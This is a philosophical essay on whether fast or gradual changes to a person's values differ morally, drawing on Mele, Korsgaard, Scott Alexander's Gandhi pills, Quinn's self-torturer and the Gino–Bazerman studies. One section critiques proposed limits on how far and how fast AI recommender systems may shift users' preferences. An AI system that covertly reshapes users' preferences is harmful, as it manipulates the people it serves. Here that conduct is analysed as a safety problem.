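In Douglas's example, Smith freely takes a pill. If it works at once, he gives up the chance to change his mind partway through. Does he lose any valuable freedom?

John Harris thinks that a person loses something valuable if he is no longer free to do wrong. He appeals to Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made human beings able to stand but free to fall. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, quotes Harris's comment on the passage: "sufficiency to stand is worthless, literally morally bankrupt, without freedom to fall." Douglas compares this to a familiar defense of religious belief, that God permits evil because human beings could not be free without the power to do it.

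Harris's objection holds only if the pill reduces Smith's freedom to have bad motives and act on them, and if that freedom is worth keeping. Douglas doubts both. He concedes that a drug which gave him a powerful desire to donate to charity might restrict his freedom, by introducing a brute urge that he had to obey. But he also describes James, a judge who grew up among racists and knows that his emotional reactions still make him harsher toward African-American defendants. A drug that dampened those reactions would remove an obstacle to doing what James already thinks is right. He would seem to lose only the ability to be biased against his will. Even when an intervention reduces someone's freedom to do evil, the loss may be worth it. Nobody thinks a bystander should refrain from stopping a murder because doing so would restrict the murderer's freedom.

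This reply works well for James because he disowns his bias. It would be less convincing if he had thought about race for years and sincerely approved of his contempt, since the drug would then be changing a view he regards as his own. But a judge like that would not volunteer. Most people who freely take a drug to rid themselves of an emotion have already rejected it, which is why Smith's choice matters much more than the speed of his pill. Harris's objection does not depend on speed either, because a drug that took ten years to make Smith incapable of cruelty would leave him with as little freedom to be cruel as one that took a night.

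Speed is more relevant to another of Harris's worries, that people will overshoot. Some of the dispositions that lead to wrongdoing are also necessary for a moral life. Too much love for his own family makes a person unfair to everyone else, but he would be no better with none. Douglas agrees that such emotions need fine-tuning and that the available methods are blunt. He replies that much of medicine is risky in the same way, and that doctors respond by being careful and refining their treatments. One way to be careful is to start with a small dose. A man who lowers his aggression a little at a time can stop when he no longer shouts at his children but would still defend them. If he took everything at once, he would have to guess the right amount beforehand.

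### Beth wakes up like Ann

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes two colleagues in a philosophy department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented, but she has thought carefully about her life over many years and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive. He also hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values and erase any that compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to get to the office. She is surprised, but when she examines her new values, she approves of them wholeheartedly, just as Ann approves of hers.

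Mele thinks that Ann holds her values autonomously and that Beth, at least at first, does not. No test of how they feel or reason now would tell them apart, so the difference must lie in how they acquired their values. The dean bypassed Beth's capacity to weigh, accept or reject the change to her values. Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, disagreed with Mele's view. He thought that autonomy depends on how someone's desires and commitments fit together now, whatever caused them.

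Cases like Beth's play a large part in the debate about free will. McKenna (2012) describes manipulation arguments as all starting with someone who is covertly manipulated into having the psychology she then acts on. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, reports two explanations of why such people seem unfree. Philosophers who think free will is incompatible with determinism say the victim lacks ultimate control over what she does. Many of their opponents say the manipulation damaged her psychological capacities. The second explanation fits Beth's case poorly, because she reasons as well as she ever did. The obvious damage is that a process she had no part in wiped out her old values.

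Roughly, on Mele's account, a person does not hold a value autonomously if she acquired it through a process that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, she can't in practice get rid of it, she did not arrange the process herself, and nothing else she values or used to value, apart from values implanted in the same way, would support her adopting it. None of these conditions concerns how long the process takes. If the brainwashers had needed ten years of secret treatments to change Beth's values, she would still meet every condition, just as she does after one night.

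Smith does not meet them, however fast his pill works, because he arranged to take it and his existing values supported the result. Neither does a man in another of Douglas's examples, who wishes he felt more for the global poor. He sets his television to flash pictures of their suffering too briefly for him to see consciously, and his sympathy gradually increases without any reasoning on his part. Douglas admits that some people will find this troubling, but he doubts that it is wrong. The most natural explanation for why it would not be wrong is that the man did it to himself.

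Beth approves of her new life, which might give her back some of the control she lost. In a comment on Focquaert and Schermer's paper, Justin Caouette imagines Manuel, a man who is proud of not caring about anyone. His mother secretly makes him more empathetic while he sleeps, and he wakes up surprised to find that he cares about other people. Caouette asks why Manuel should be any less able to reflect on the change and explain it than someone who has matured or had an epiphany. Focquaert and Schermer reply that people can take a stand on a change when they still have most of their old goals and values, but that after a radical change it is unclear whose stand it is. They follow the philosopher Gerald Dworkin in holding that approval makes a value one's own only if manipulation did not also produce the approval, since otherwise brainwashing would be justified whenever it made its victims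 approve of it.

That seems right about Beth, because her brainwashers gave her the standards she now uses to judge what they did. It is less clear about Manuel, because becoming more empathetic may not have changed everything he would use to judge the change. In both cases, approval that comes only afterwards is weak evidence that the change was acceptable, and it would be just as weak if the change had taken years.

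### Taking responsibility

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give time a more definite role. They argue that a responsible person must be able to recognize reasons, including some moral ones, and act on them. The process that leads to her actions must also be her own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which means she comes to see herself as the source of her actions, accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and bases this view of herself appropriately on the evidence. Most people do this as children, while adults gradually teach them that they will have to answer for what they do.

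Beth took responsibility long ago for the way she used to make decisions. On the morning after the brainwashing, she has not yet taken responsibility for whatever the dean has replaced it with. This supports the feeling that an overnight change leaves a person with motives that are not yet her own, since nobody can learn to answer for a new way of deciding the moment they receive it.

But Beth can do the learning afterward. If somebody told her what the dean had done, she could spend a year examining her new devotion to work and then decide whether to fight it or take responsibility for it. The brainwashing would still be a serious wrong, but she might become responsible for how she lives. She needs time to reflect while knowing what was done to her, and a slow manipulation would not have given her that. Fischer and Ravizza do not count people as morally responsible if their view of themselves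 comes from an electronic implant, and they would have the same reason not to if the implant took a decade to produce that view. Slow moral education avoids the problem because of what the teachers do during those years, though Derk Pereboom's series of four cases, which starts with manipulation and ends with only ordinary causes, challenges even that claim.

### Who is the author of the change

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, a reply to Parfit first published in 1989, Korsgaard asks who starts a change. Parfit begins with psychological links, while Korsgaard, following Kant, begins with the fact that people have to act. She imagines that the two halves of someone's brain disagree and send contradictory orders to his limbs. Neither half can do anything until they settle the matter, because they share one body. The same pressure applies over time, because nobody can pursue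 a career or a friendship without treating the person who will carry it on as herself.

On this view, some psychological links matter more than others, and Korsgaard calls the more important ones "authorial". A belief that a woman has examined and endorsed is more truly hers than one she has held since childhood and never questioned. Korsgaard notes that philosophers who write about identity like to tell stories about mad surgeons and stress how much the patient has changed. She suspects that we react at least as much to the surgeon as to the size of the change. If the patient had chosen the change herself, we might not think she had lost her identity, even if she became very different.

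Korsgaard therefore does not object to a technique just because it is quick. If she could overcome cowardice by surgery or medication rather than long practice, she writes, she might prefer the easier route. She thinks the mechanism should not matter as long as a good will lies behind the wish for courage and the result is real courage. It does matter who initiates its use. By this standard, the man who takes a pill to end his racism reforms himself, while Beth's change is not her own doing. Korsgaard also quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint about people who follow custom so completely that it never occurs to them to want anything else. Their values may have formed over a lifetime, but are hardly their own work.

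Korsgaard leaves open whether someone who changes drastically in response to a tragedy has changed herself or been changed by it. Another difficulty is that volunteers may get something they did not ask for. Suppose the coward has his operation and wakes up reckless. He chose the operation, but recklessness is not real courage, and he authored the result only in the sense that a man who presses the wrong button authors what follows. When the outcome is uncertain, a single decision at the start gives the patient only part of the authorship that Korsgaard wants. He would have more if he could stop or reverse the process once he saw what it was doing.

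Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel turn a similar idea into a legal claim. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), they argue that people have a right to mental self-determination, which limits how others may change their mental states. They distinguish indirect interventions, which pass through a person's internal processes, from direct ones, which bypass them and so leave her less control. Focquaert and Schermer agree that respect for persons rules out direct interventions without consent, and they see legal support for this in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union and the European Convention on Human Rights. All four writers would allow direct interventions with informed consent, within limits.

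Levy's examples cast doubt on the line Bublitz and Merkel draw, because an advertisement that exploits a man's loneliness passes through his mind and may still leave him with very little control. But a right of this kind would be a right to decide, and someone could violate it in a second or over twenty years.

### A month's trial and a drop a day

Two invented cases help to separate speed from bypassing. Vera cares about money more than anything else and wishes she didn't. After thinking about it for two months, she has a device fitted, and by the next morning she cares most about her friends and her town. After thirty days the device switches itself off and her old values return, but she remembers the whole month. She then keeps her old values unless she goes back to the clinic and asks for the new ones permanently.

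Martin cares about money in the same way. Every morning for ten years, his wife secretly puts a drop of a drug in his coffee. Each drop makes him care very slightly less about money and more about his friends and his town, and he ends up with the values Vera had during her month.

Vera's change is large, passive and abrupt, and much faster than Martin's. Yet she weighs it beforehand, experiences it, and weighs it again with her old values restored, so nobody bypasses her judgment. Martin has ten years to object but doesn't know there is anything to object to. I think most people would much rather be treated like Vera. Her case has everything Focquaert and Schermer value in therapy except selective endorsement, and a better device might allow that too, by letting her keep her new love of her friends without the new interest in her town. The protection people associate with slow change can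 therefore be present in a fast change and completely absent from a slow one.

This comparison doesn't isolate speed, because the cases also differ in secrecy and consent. To do that, we can change the speed within each case. Suppose that Martin's wife puts the entire dose into a single cup of coffee. He now has one morning on which he might catch her instead of 3,650. If his chance of catching her on any given morning is p, and is the same every day, then his chance of catching her at some point in n mornings is

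1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Let p be one in a thousand. With a single cup, he has a 0.1 percent chance of catching her. With daily drops, he has a 97 percent chance, and the odds are even that he will do so by about day 693, when the drug has done only 19 percent of its work. So slowness does help Martin, provided that he has some chance of finding out. If the drug has no taste and his wife never slips up, p is zero, and ten years protect him no better than one morning. (Nor does his wife behave any better by giving him a chance that she is doing her best to eliminate.)

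Suppose instead that Vera's device takes ten years, and that she can switch it off at any time. She can stop after two years and keep a fifth of the change, which may be just what she wants. But she never gets to look back on the complete change with her old values restored, and by the eighth year she is deciding whether to continue with mostly new values. The slow device gives her more chances to stop, but the fast one lets her try the complete change and then reverse it, so I don't see that the slow one respects her more.

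Speed matters more if the change is irreversible. Vera could still take as long as she liked to think beforehand, and medicine already handles many irreversible decisions by requiring a wait before the procedure, without slowing the procedure itself. In the United States, Medicaid normally pays for a woman's sterilization only if she waits thirty days between consenting and having the operation. But Vera can't learn by waiting what it will be like to care about different things. She may discover only by living with the new values that she dislikes them, or that they have effects nobody predicted. A gradual change would let her find that out while she could still keep most of her old values.

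So speed explains part of the reaction to abrupt rewriting, but only when the change is hard to undo, the person cannot learn enough about it in advance, and she would be able to notice a slower change and stop it. A fast change then deprives her of that valuable chance. Speed explains little of the horror at what the dean does to Beth, who would have had no say at any speed. It gives Smith a reason to hesitate if his pill is irreversible, but perhaps not a strong one, since the only thing he could permanently lose is an emotion he is trying to get rid of.

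## Small steps that add up to a change the person would have refused

Being able to stop a gradual change in her values protects a person only if she still wants to stop. She judges each step by the values she has when she reaches it, and the earlier steps have already altered those values. She can therefore agree to every step, knowing exactly what it will do, and end up with values she would have refused if offered them at the start.

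### How every step can be acceptable

A vegetarian who thinks killing animals is wrong agrees to eat fish when friends cook it, because refusing is awkward and she supposes fish suffer less. After a year of this, killing animals bothers her less, and she agrees to eat chicken too. If someone had asked her to eat chicken at the start, she would have refused.

To put this generally, call the person's successive states v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₙ. Each state includes her values at that stage and whatever comes with them, such as money or easier dinners. Let "a ≻ᵢ b" mean that she prefers a to b when she judges by the values she has in state vᵢ. She accepts every step if

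v₁ ≻₀ v₀, v₂ ≻₁ v₁, …, vₙ ≻ₙ₋₁ vₙ₋₁

and she would have refused the whole change if

v₀ ≻₀ vₙ

A person can accept each small step from v₀ to vₙ when it comes and still have refused the whole change at the start. The two would conflict if a single self made all the comparisons and her preferences were transitive, so that preferring c to b and b to a meant preferring c to a. But the self at the start makes only two of the comparisons. She prefers v₁ to v₀ and v₀ to vₙ, which is consistent. Later selves, with different values, make the rest.

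In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster uses "persuasion" for this pattern, in which a series of short-term improvements leads someone who first preferred x to prefer y. He uses "seduction" for cases where someone first forces y on a person, who then comes to like it. Persuasion in Elster's sense does not require an argument, so the vegetarian's friends count as persuading her when they change her preferences through their cooking.

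The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker takes a more cheerful view of the same pattern. In *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (2012), he calls a series of situations an improvement sequence if a person who has got used to each one prefers the next. He thinks people generally grow attached to what they have. In a well-known experiment, for example, students who have just received a free coffee mug want more money for it than other students will pay. So someone may refuse to move from situation A to situation B in one jump, yet reach B by small steps, each of which she welcomes. Von Weizsäcker regards B as superior to A in that case, provided that no improvement sequence leads back to where it started.

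Von Weizsäcker illustrates the danger of circles with a man who wants things more once he has lost them. The man sells his piano for €500, misses it, buys it back for €700, and then accepts a gift of €200. Each step looks like an improvement to him, but he ends up where he started. Von Weizsäcker reports a proof that, within his model, such circles are impossible exactly when people's preferences adapt in the ordinary direction, toward favoring what they already have.

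### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's 2012 post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates the pattern with a numerical example. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts. He can then take the same offer again as many times as he likes.

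Suppose each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to five points more murderous than he is now. The original Gandhi would therefore accept $5 million to go down to 95 percent. But the 95-percent Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares slightly less about pacifism.

| Pills taken | Reluctance to murder | Lowest level he would now accept | Money so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | $0 |
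| 1 | 99% | 94% | $1 million |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | $5 million |
| 50 | 50% | 45% | $50 million |
| 95 | 5% | 0% | $95 million |

Alexander tells the story in blocks of five pills, but under this rule the limit moves with every pill. Gandhi starts five pills away from it and is still five pills away after taking ninety-five. He never reaches a point where the next pill seems too much, and he ends with $100 million and no reluctance to murder. He would have refused the same $100 million for a single pill that removed all his reluctance at once.

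The story is a problem for von Weizsäcker's test. The killer with $100 million is at the end of an improvement sequence that starts from the pacifist. He would be unlikely to pay to become a pacifist again, so the sequence doesn't circle back, and the test counts his situation as superior. Von Weizsäcker takes it as an axiom that people prefer such a path to staying where they are, even though they know their preferences will change along the way. That is plausible for the consumption choices he has in mind, since someone who expects to acquire a taste for opera has little reason to fear the process. But if Gandhi saw the whole table before taking the first pill, he would not prefer the path to staying where he was.

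### Why the stopping point has to bind

Gandhi could keep himself safe by refusing the first pill. Alexander finds this odd as well, since the 99-percent Gandhi might be nearly indistinguishable from the original and would have a million dollars to give away. By his original values, Gandhi does best if he takes five pills and stops. But if he only resolves to stop, the 95-percent Gandhi has to carry out that resolution, and he would want to take five more.

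Alexander suggests that Gandhi needs a conspicuous stopping point that he commits in advance to defend. He calls this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on points that stand out. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep that oath, he could leave his most treasured possessions with a friend, with orders to destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth.

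Even this works only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the possessions are worth $3 million to him. He would not give them up for the sixth pill alone, which pays $1 million. But the 95-percent Gandhi is willing to take five more pills for $5 million, and the friend can destroy the possessions only once. Unless he thinks another five points of pacifism are worth more than $2 million, he will take the pills and let the friend destroy the possessions.

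The penalty must also be something the later Gandhi still minds. A threat to harm strangers would deter him less with every pill. An oath is better because the pills in the story don't affect his honesty, but many real changes would. A young politician who resolves to take only small favors from donors is relying on a scruple that those favors may wear down.

A fence can sometimes hold without any penalty for crossing it. Alexander describes playing a computer game in the evening and planning to be in bed by midnight. At midnight he wants another ten minutes, at 12:10 he wants ten more, and he is still playing at sunrise. If he sees the choice as one between stopping at midnight and stopping at 12:10, he always picks 12:10. If he sees it as one between stopping at midnight and probably playing all night, he may be scared enough to turn off the computer. The 95-percent Gandhi could reason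 the same way, since he still doesn't want to become a murderer. But he has to believe that he wouldn't keep to a new fence at 90 percent, and he may easily persuade himself that he would. Once he has few scruples left, he no longer fears the bottom of the slope, so this reasoning won't stop him.

In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster describes the title essay of *Ulysses and the Sirens* as a discussion of "precommitment or self-binding". Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them. He wants to steer towards them only while he can hear them, and afterwards he is glad he was tied up. Gandhi's case is harder because his change is permanent. His friend has to enforce the original Gandhi's wishes against the changed Gandhi, and no later Gandhi will thank him for it. The wife of Parfit's young Russian is in the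 same position when her husband asks her to let him keep his land. A fence of this kind lets the earlier self decide, whether or not it should.

### When the values stay fixed

Small steps can also ruin someone whose values never change. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (reprinted in *Morality and Action*, 1994), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can either leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one setting, in which case he receives $10,000. He can never turn it back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he seems to have a good reason to turn it up every week. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and the highest are so painful that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to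 0.

If he advances every week, he will reach the top in a little over nineteen years and have $10 million. At the start of each week he may try other settings before the dial goes back to its place, so he can learn what is coming. Even with this much time and knowledge, he still has his reason to take the next step.

The self-torturer's case differs logically from the pills because his preferences are not transitive. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, and he holds all these preferences at once. The original Gandhi's preferences are transitive, with 95 percent and $5 million at the top. At the end, the self-torturer bitterly regrets what he has done, while the last Gandhi has no complaint.

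Quinn thinks the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, quotes his principle that "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences) still binds". White objects that this doesn't explain enough. A man might make no plan, assume he'll stop before the pain gets too bad, and go all the way to 1,000. He would not have broken any plan, but he would clearly have gone wrong. Saying that his mistake was failing to plan doesn't help, because another man might also fail to plan but stop in good time and avoid the worst of the error.

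Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman offer a different explanation, which White discusses. The self-torturer wants a life relatively free of pain, a goal vague enough that no single advance of the dial determines whether he achieves it. Writing a good book is similar, since it takes a lot of typing but doesn't require the author to type on any particular afternoon. Each advance may therefore be reasonable even though the whole series is irrational. White himself thinks the self-torturer should be guided by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted one.

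White's view applies only partly to changes of value. The self-torturer has one set of values throughout, and they determine which plans are reasonable. Gandhi's values change as he takes the pills, so the original man could reasonably plan to take five, and the 95-percent man could reasonably plan to take ten in all. But White's view still helps us judge the seller, who cannot defend the outcome by pointing out that Gandhi agreed a hundred times, since the original man would not have agreed to any plan that included more than five pills.

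The steps don't have to be imperceptible either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how decisions that make sense individually can fit together badly when a person cannot rank her options. For instance, a woman who cannot say whether a career in law is better or worse for her than one in music leaves a well-paid law job to become a musician. A few years later, she leaves music for a law job that is worse than her first. She noticed both moves and could defend each one, but together they took her from a good law job to a worse one.

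### A limit on each step and a limit on the total

If many small steps can produce a change that a person would never accept as one large step, an obvious safeguard is to limit both the size of each step and the total change. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose something similar in their workshop paper, *Constructive Alignment*. They accept that AI systems which influence what users want will inevitably change people's preferences, and they want to limit how far and how fast. Their example is a recommender system that aims at immediate enjoyment and shows people more and more short, exciting content. Over time, its users may lose their attention span and their interest in anything longer.

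They write θₜ for the person's preferences at time t, π for the system's policy (its rule for choosing what to do), and π₀ for a baseline policy that serves as a comparison. The expected value E[θₜ] averages over the ways things might go, and d is some measure of distance. The person's divergence from the baseline at time t is

Δθ(t; π, π₀) = d(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

The cumulative divergence is the sum of these distances from the start to the final time T:

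J_inf = Δθ(0; π, π₀) + Δθ(1; π, π₀) + … + Δθ(T; π, π₀)

A policy is admissible only if

J_inf ≤ B and Δθ(t; π, π₀) ≤ δ_max for all t

where B is a budget for total influence. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as "the maximum permitted single-step shift" and say that it limits the speed of change. But the formula doesn't measure the size of a step. It measures how far the person is from the baseline at time t, however long she took to get there. The budget is similarly odd, since it adds up her distance from the baseline at every moment and so depends on how long she stays away as well as how far she goes.

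Suppose a single number represents a person's preferences. It would stay at 0 under the baseline policy, but the system moves it to 10. The system can make the whole change at step 1 and leave the number at 10 until step 10, or it can add 1 at each of the ten steps. Let δ_max be 2 and B be 8.

| | One leap of 10 | Ten steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *The formulas as written* | | |
| Largest distance from baseline (limit 2) | 10, over the limit at step 1 | 10, over the limit at step 3 |
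| Sum of distances (limit 8) | 100, over the limit at step 1 | 55, over the limit at step 4 |
| *The limits as described in words* | | |
| Largest single shift (limit 2) | 10, over the limit at step 1 | 1, always within the limit |
| Sum of shifts (limit 8) | 10, over the limit at step 1 | 10, over the limit at step 9 |

If we read the limits as worded, the leap breaks both, while the ten small steps break only the budget. Without the budget, nothing would stop the slow change at 10 or anywhere else, because a limit on each step, like Parfit's daily threshold, doesn't limit the total. Gandhi could obey a limit of one point per pill all the way down to zero. A budget of five points would stop him after the fifth pill, as long as someone else enforced it. But the budget can't replace the limit on each step, because a budget of 8 on its own would permit a leap of 8.

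The formulas as written block the slow change sooner than the description does, because δ_max caps how far the person may ever be from the baseline. In this respect they are safer, but they do not limit speed. A system could move someone from 2 on one side of the baseline to 2 on the other in a single step, a shift of 4, without her distance from the baseline ever exceeding 2. Any lasting change, however small, also uses up the budget eventually. A distance of 1, held for nine steps, exceeds a budget of 8. Vera, who tried out new values for a month and then got her old ones back, would use up a large part of any budget even though she ended where she began.

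The formula can also miss influence because it uses averages. If a policy has an even chance of moving someone's preferences to 10 or to −10, the expected value is 0, and the formula gives a result of no influence. Kanwal and Tran call their formalism a sketch and leave the limits and the measure of distance open, so they or others may be able to fix these faults. One fix would be to measure the size of each shift and the distance from the baseline separately, for each possible course of events, before averaging.

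### What the baseline takes for granted

The choice of baseline is a harder problem. Kanwal and Tran say it might be minimal intervention in some contexts and a human tutor in education. Either choice assumes that the way a person would develop under that baseline is acceptable. Consider a teenager who, if left alone, would gradually adopt the outlook of a violent gang. A system that kept him as gentle as he is now would move him further from a no-intervention baseline every month and might exhaust its budget, while a system that did nothing would not move him from the baseline at all. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline, though useful for limiting manipulation, is inadequate where a person's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as with discrimination, addiction or violence.

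Distance also has no direction, so a shift of five points towards kindness uses as much of the budget as a shift of five points towards cruelty. Anyone who wants to treat the two shifts differently has to build the difference into the baseline, which means deciding which values are better before measuring anything. Measuring distance requires a similar decision about how much a change in a person's religion counts compared with a change in her taste in films.

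The baseline must also start from the person's values before the system began to influence her. If the designers recalculated it every month from her current preferences, the budget for changing her would reset every month. The 95-percent Gandhi resets his baseline in the same way when he proposes a fence at 90.

### Growing up

Growing up is like taking Gandhi's pills in that a person accepts every step towards an end he would have refused at the start. A boy of eight might be dismayed to learn that at thirty he will find his favorite games dull and spend his Saturdays talking about schools and kitchens. He would refuse to become that man overnight, but he is content with himself at every age from then on, including thirty. Growing up plainly isn't wrong, so this structure alone cannot be what is wrong with the pills.

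What the person wanted beforehand distinguishes the two cases better than later approval does, because the man and the last Gandhi both approve of what they have become. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that people have preferences about how their preferences change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he would benefit from a recommender system that cured the dislike. People are generally glad to change by gaining knowledge and experience, whereas manipulation changes them without their permission. Most eight-year-olds want to grow up, even if they find the details unappealing, but Gandhi does not want to become a killer.

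But the wishes themselves can change step by step. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might first change what its users want to want, and then change their other preferences with their full approval. To guard against this, one would have to consult the wishes people had before the process began. Those earlier wishes aren't decisive either. A boy may sincerely wish never to grow up, but his wish counts for less than Gandhi's because he knows so little about what he is rejecting.

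We can better tell the cases apart by asking what moves the person from each step to the next. A million dollars gives Gandhi a reason to swallow a pill but no reason to care less about murder, and his values change only as a side effect of what he does for pay. The boy usually loses interest in his games because he has exhausted them and discovered things he finds more rewarding, so his experience is relevant to the values it changes. The vegetarian's case depends on why she stopped minding. If she had looked into how chickens live and die and concluded that she had been mistaken, she would have changed her mind for a reason. If she got used to eating chicken because it made dinner easier, her case is closer to Gandhi's.

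Many real changes in values have more than one kind of cause. A medical student who wept over her first dying patient may hardly react to her fiftieth, which would have appalled her at eighteen. Part of the change may come from learning that she can't help patients much while she is crying, and part from six years of too little sleep. She accepted both parts at the same pace, but she has reason to try to reverse only the part caused by lack of sleep.

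## Why gradual change attracts less objection

A medical student who hardly reacts to her fiftieth dying patient may never have noticed that she was changing, and the people who saw her every day may not have noticed either. People seldom object to changes they haven't noticed, which may be an unflattering explanation of why they tolerate gradual reform but recoil from abrupt rewriting. The slow change may be just as large and matter just as much, but no single day of it is striking enough to provoke an objection.

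### Hume's explanation

In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume explained why we still call a thing the same after it changes. He thought that a mass of matter that gains or loses any part is, strictly speaking, no longer the same mass. We ignore small changes because our thoughts pass so smoothly from the thing before the change to the thing after it that we hardly notice the difference. We judge how small a change is in proportion to the whole, so we would call a planet the same if it lost a mountain, but a change of a few inches is enough to make some bodies seem different.

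Hume argued that a large change usually makes us say that one thing has replaced another. We are less inclined to say so when the change happens "gradually and insensibly", because nothing interrupts the observer's train of thought. He believed that we judge the identity of people as we judge that of ships and oak trees, and that the identity we ascribe to a human mind is "only a fictitious one".

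Suppose the racist man reforms over ten years. His wife sees him every day and never feels that she is living with somebody new. A friend who moves to Australia at the start and returns at the end is about as astonished as he would have been if the man had reformed by taking a pill. Both are looking at the same man, so their different reactions must come from how often they have seen him. Hume also accounted for the friend's reaction, writing that we hesitate to call a thing the same once we observe that its changes have become considerable, however gradual they were.

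Hume also thought that we barely notice the changes we expect. A river replaces all its water in less than a day, but nobody calls it a new river, because we expect its water to change. People expect character to change over decades, not overnight, so part of their aversion to the pill may be surprise. If such pills were common, the surprise would wear off, even though their effects would be the same.

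Hume sets no limit on how fast a person's character can change when he discusses such changes directly. He compares the mind to a republic, which can replace its members and even its laws and constitution while remaining the same republic. A person may likewise change his "character and disposition" without losing his identity, because cause and effect still connect the parts of his mind. The comparison allows for sudden change, since a republic can adopt a new constitution in an afternoon.

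If Hume is right, the feeling that the slow reformer is still himself while the man who took the pill is not comes more from the spectators than from either man. That weakens the argument from identity, but not the objection that a sudden change can deprive someone of the chance to stop halfway, since he loses that chance whether or not anybody is watching. Hume's explanation also doesn't show which reaction needs correcting. If the pill and the ten years deserve the same response, people may be too hard on the pill or too easy on slow changes.

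### Watching someone else's standards slip

Hume relied on everyday observation. The best-known attempt to test the moral version of his idea is *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), in which participants checked other people's estimates of how much money was in a jar of pennies. On each of 16 rounds, the checker saw a photograph of a jar and an estimate, then either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that she honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the truth.

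The jars always held about $10. Half the checkers saw estimates that stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round to $14. From round 11, both groups saw the same estimates, which were about 40 percent too high. Checkers earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but one approval in ten was inspected at random, and the checker paid a $5 fine if the estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and cost 50 cents in expected fines, so a checker who cared only about money had little reason to prefer approving or rejecting it.

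Gino and Bazerman ran four versions and reported the same pattern in all of them.

| Study | Participants | Approvals after a gradual rise | Approvals after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paid for approving | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| 2. Paid for approving (two rounds only) | 74 | 43% | 12% |
| 3. Paid for approving | 73 | 56% | 32% |
| 3. Paid a flat fee | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| 4. Paid for accurate checking | 65 | 19% | 3% |

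In the second study, the checkers made their own estimates in the last four rounds and earned money for accuracy. Those who had seen the estimates rise gradually guessed $11.14 on average, against $10.23 for those who had seen them jump. In the third, the gradual group decided faster (5.6 seconds against 7.4) and was less likely to complete word fragments such as "FR___" with words like "fraud". Gino and Bazerman concluded that the gradual group had partly failed to notice that anything was wrong, as Hume would have predicted.

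There is good reason not to rely on these results. Ethics Unwrapped's *learning from an academic scandal* describes substantial evidence that Gino committed academic fraud in a study behind a different paper, published in 2012, and refers to several other offenses. Gino denies wrongdoing. After the allegations, her co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a website recording who collected the data for their joint papers and who has seen it. Bazerman's entry for the 2009 paper states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies. He never had the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he added that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it had not confirmed the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

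None of this proves that anyone invented the data in the 2009 paper. The failed replication was also not independent, since Bazerman took part in it. But he had good reason to hope it would succeed, which makes his change of mind more persuasive. No independent team appears to have published a successful replication.

The published figures are also puzzling. In the first study, the gradual group saw an estimate of $14.02 in round 11 and $14.01 in round 12, yet approvals rose from 26 percent to 61 percent. Gino and Bazerman suggest that checkers may have become less sensitive to violations as they saw more of them. But this group had seen inflated estimates since round 2, so it is hard to see why they would suddenly become so much more lenient in round 12.

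The vision research that gave Gino and Bazerman the idea still stands. They cite work by the psychologist Daniel Simons showing that people often miss gradual changes in a scene they are looking at. This supports Hume's claim about noticing, but failing to see a building fade from a photograph is different from failing to object to something.

### Temptation in small steps

People might also be more willing to do wrong themselves if they work up to it gradually. In *The slippery slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues attributed this to moral disengagement, the habit of talking oneself out of guilt. A small offense is easy to excuse, and excusing it makes the next one easier. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of their four experiments, in which 73 students solved math problems over three rounds, marked their own answers and paid themselves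 from an envelope. Hidden codes on the papers let the researchers find out later who had cheated.

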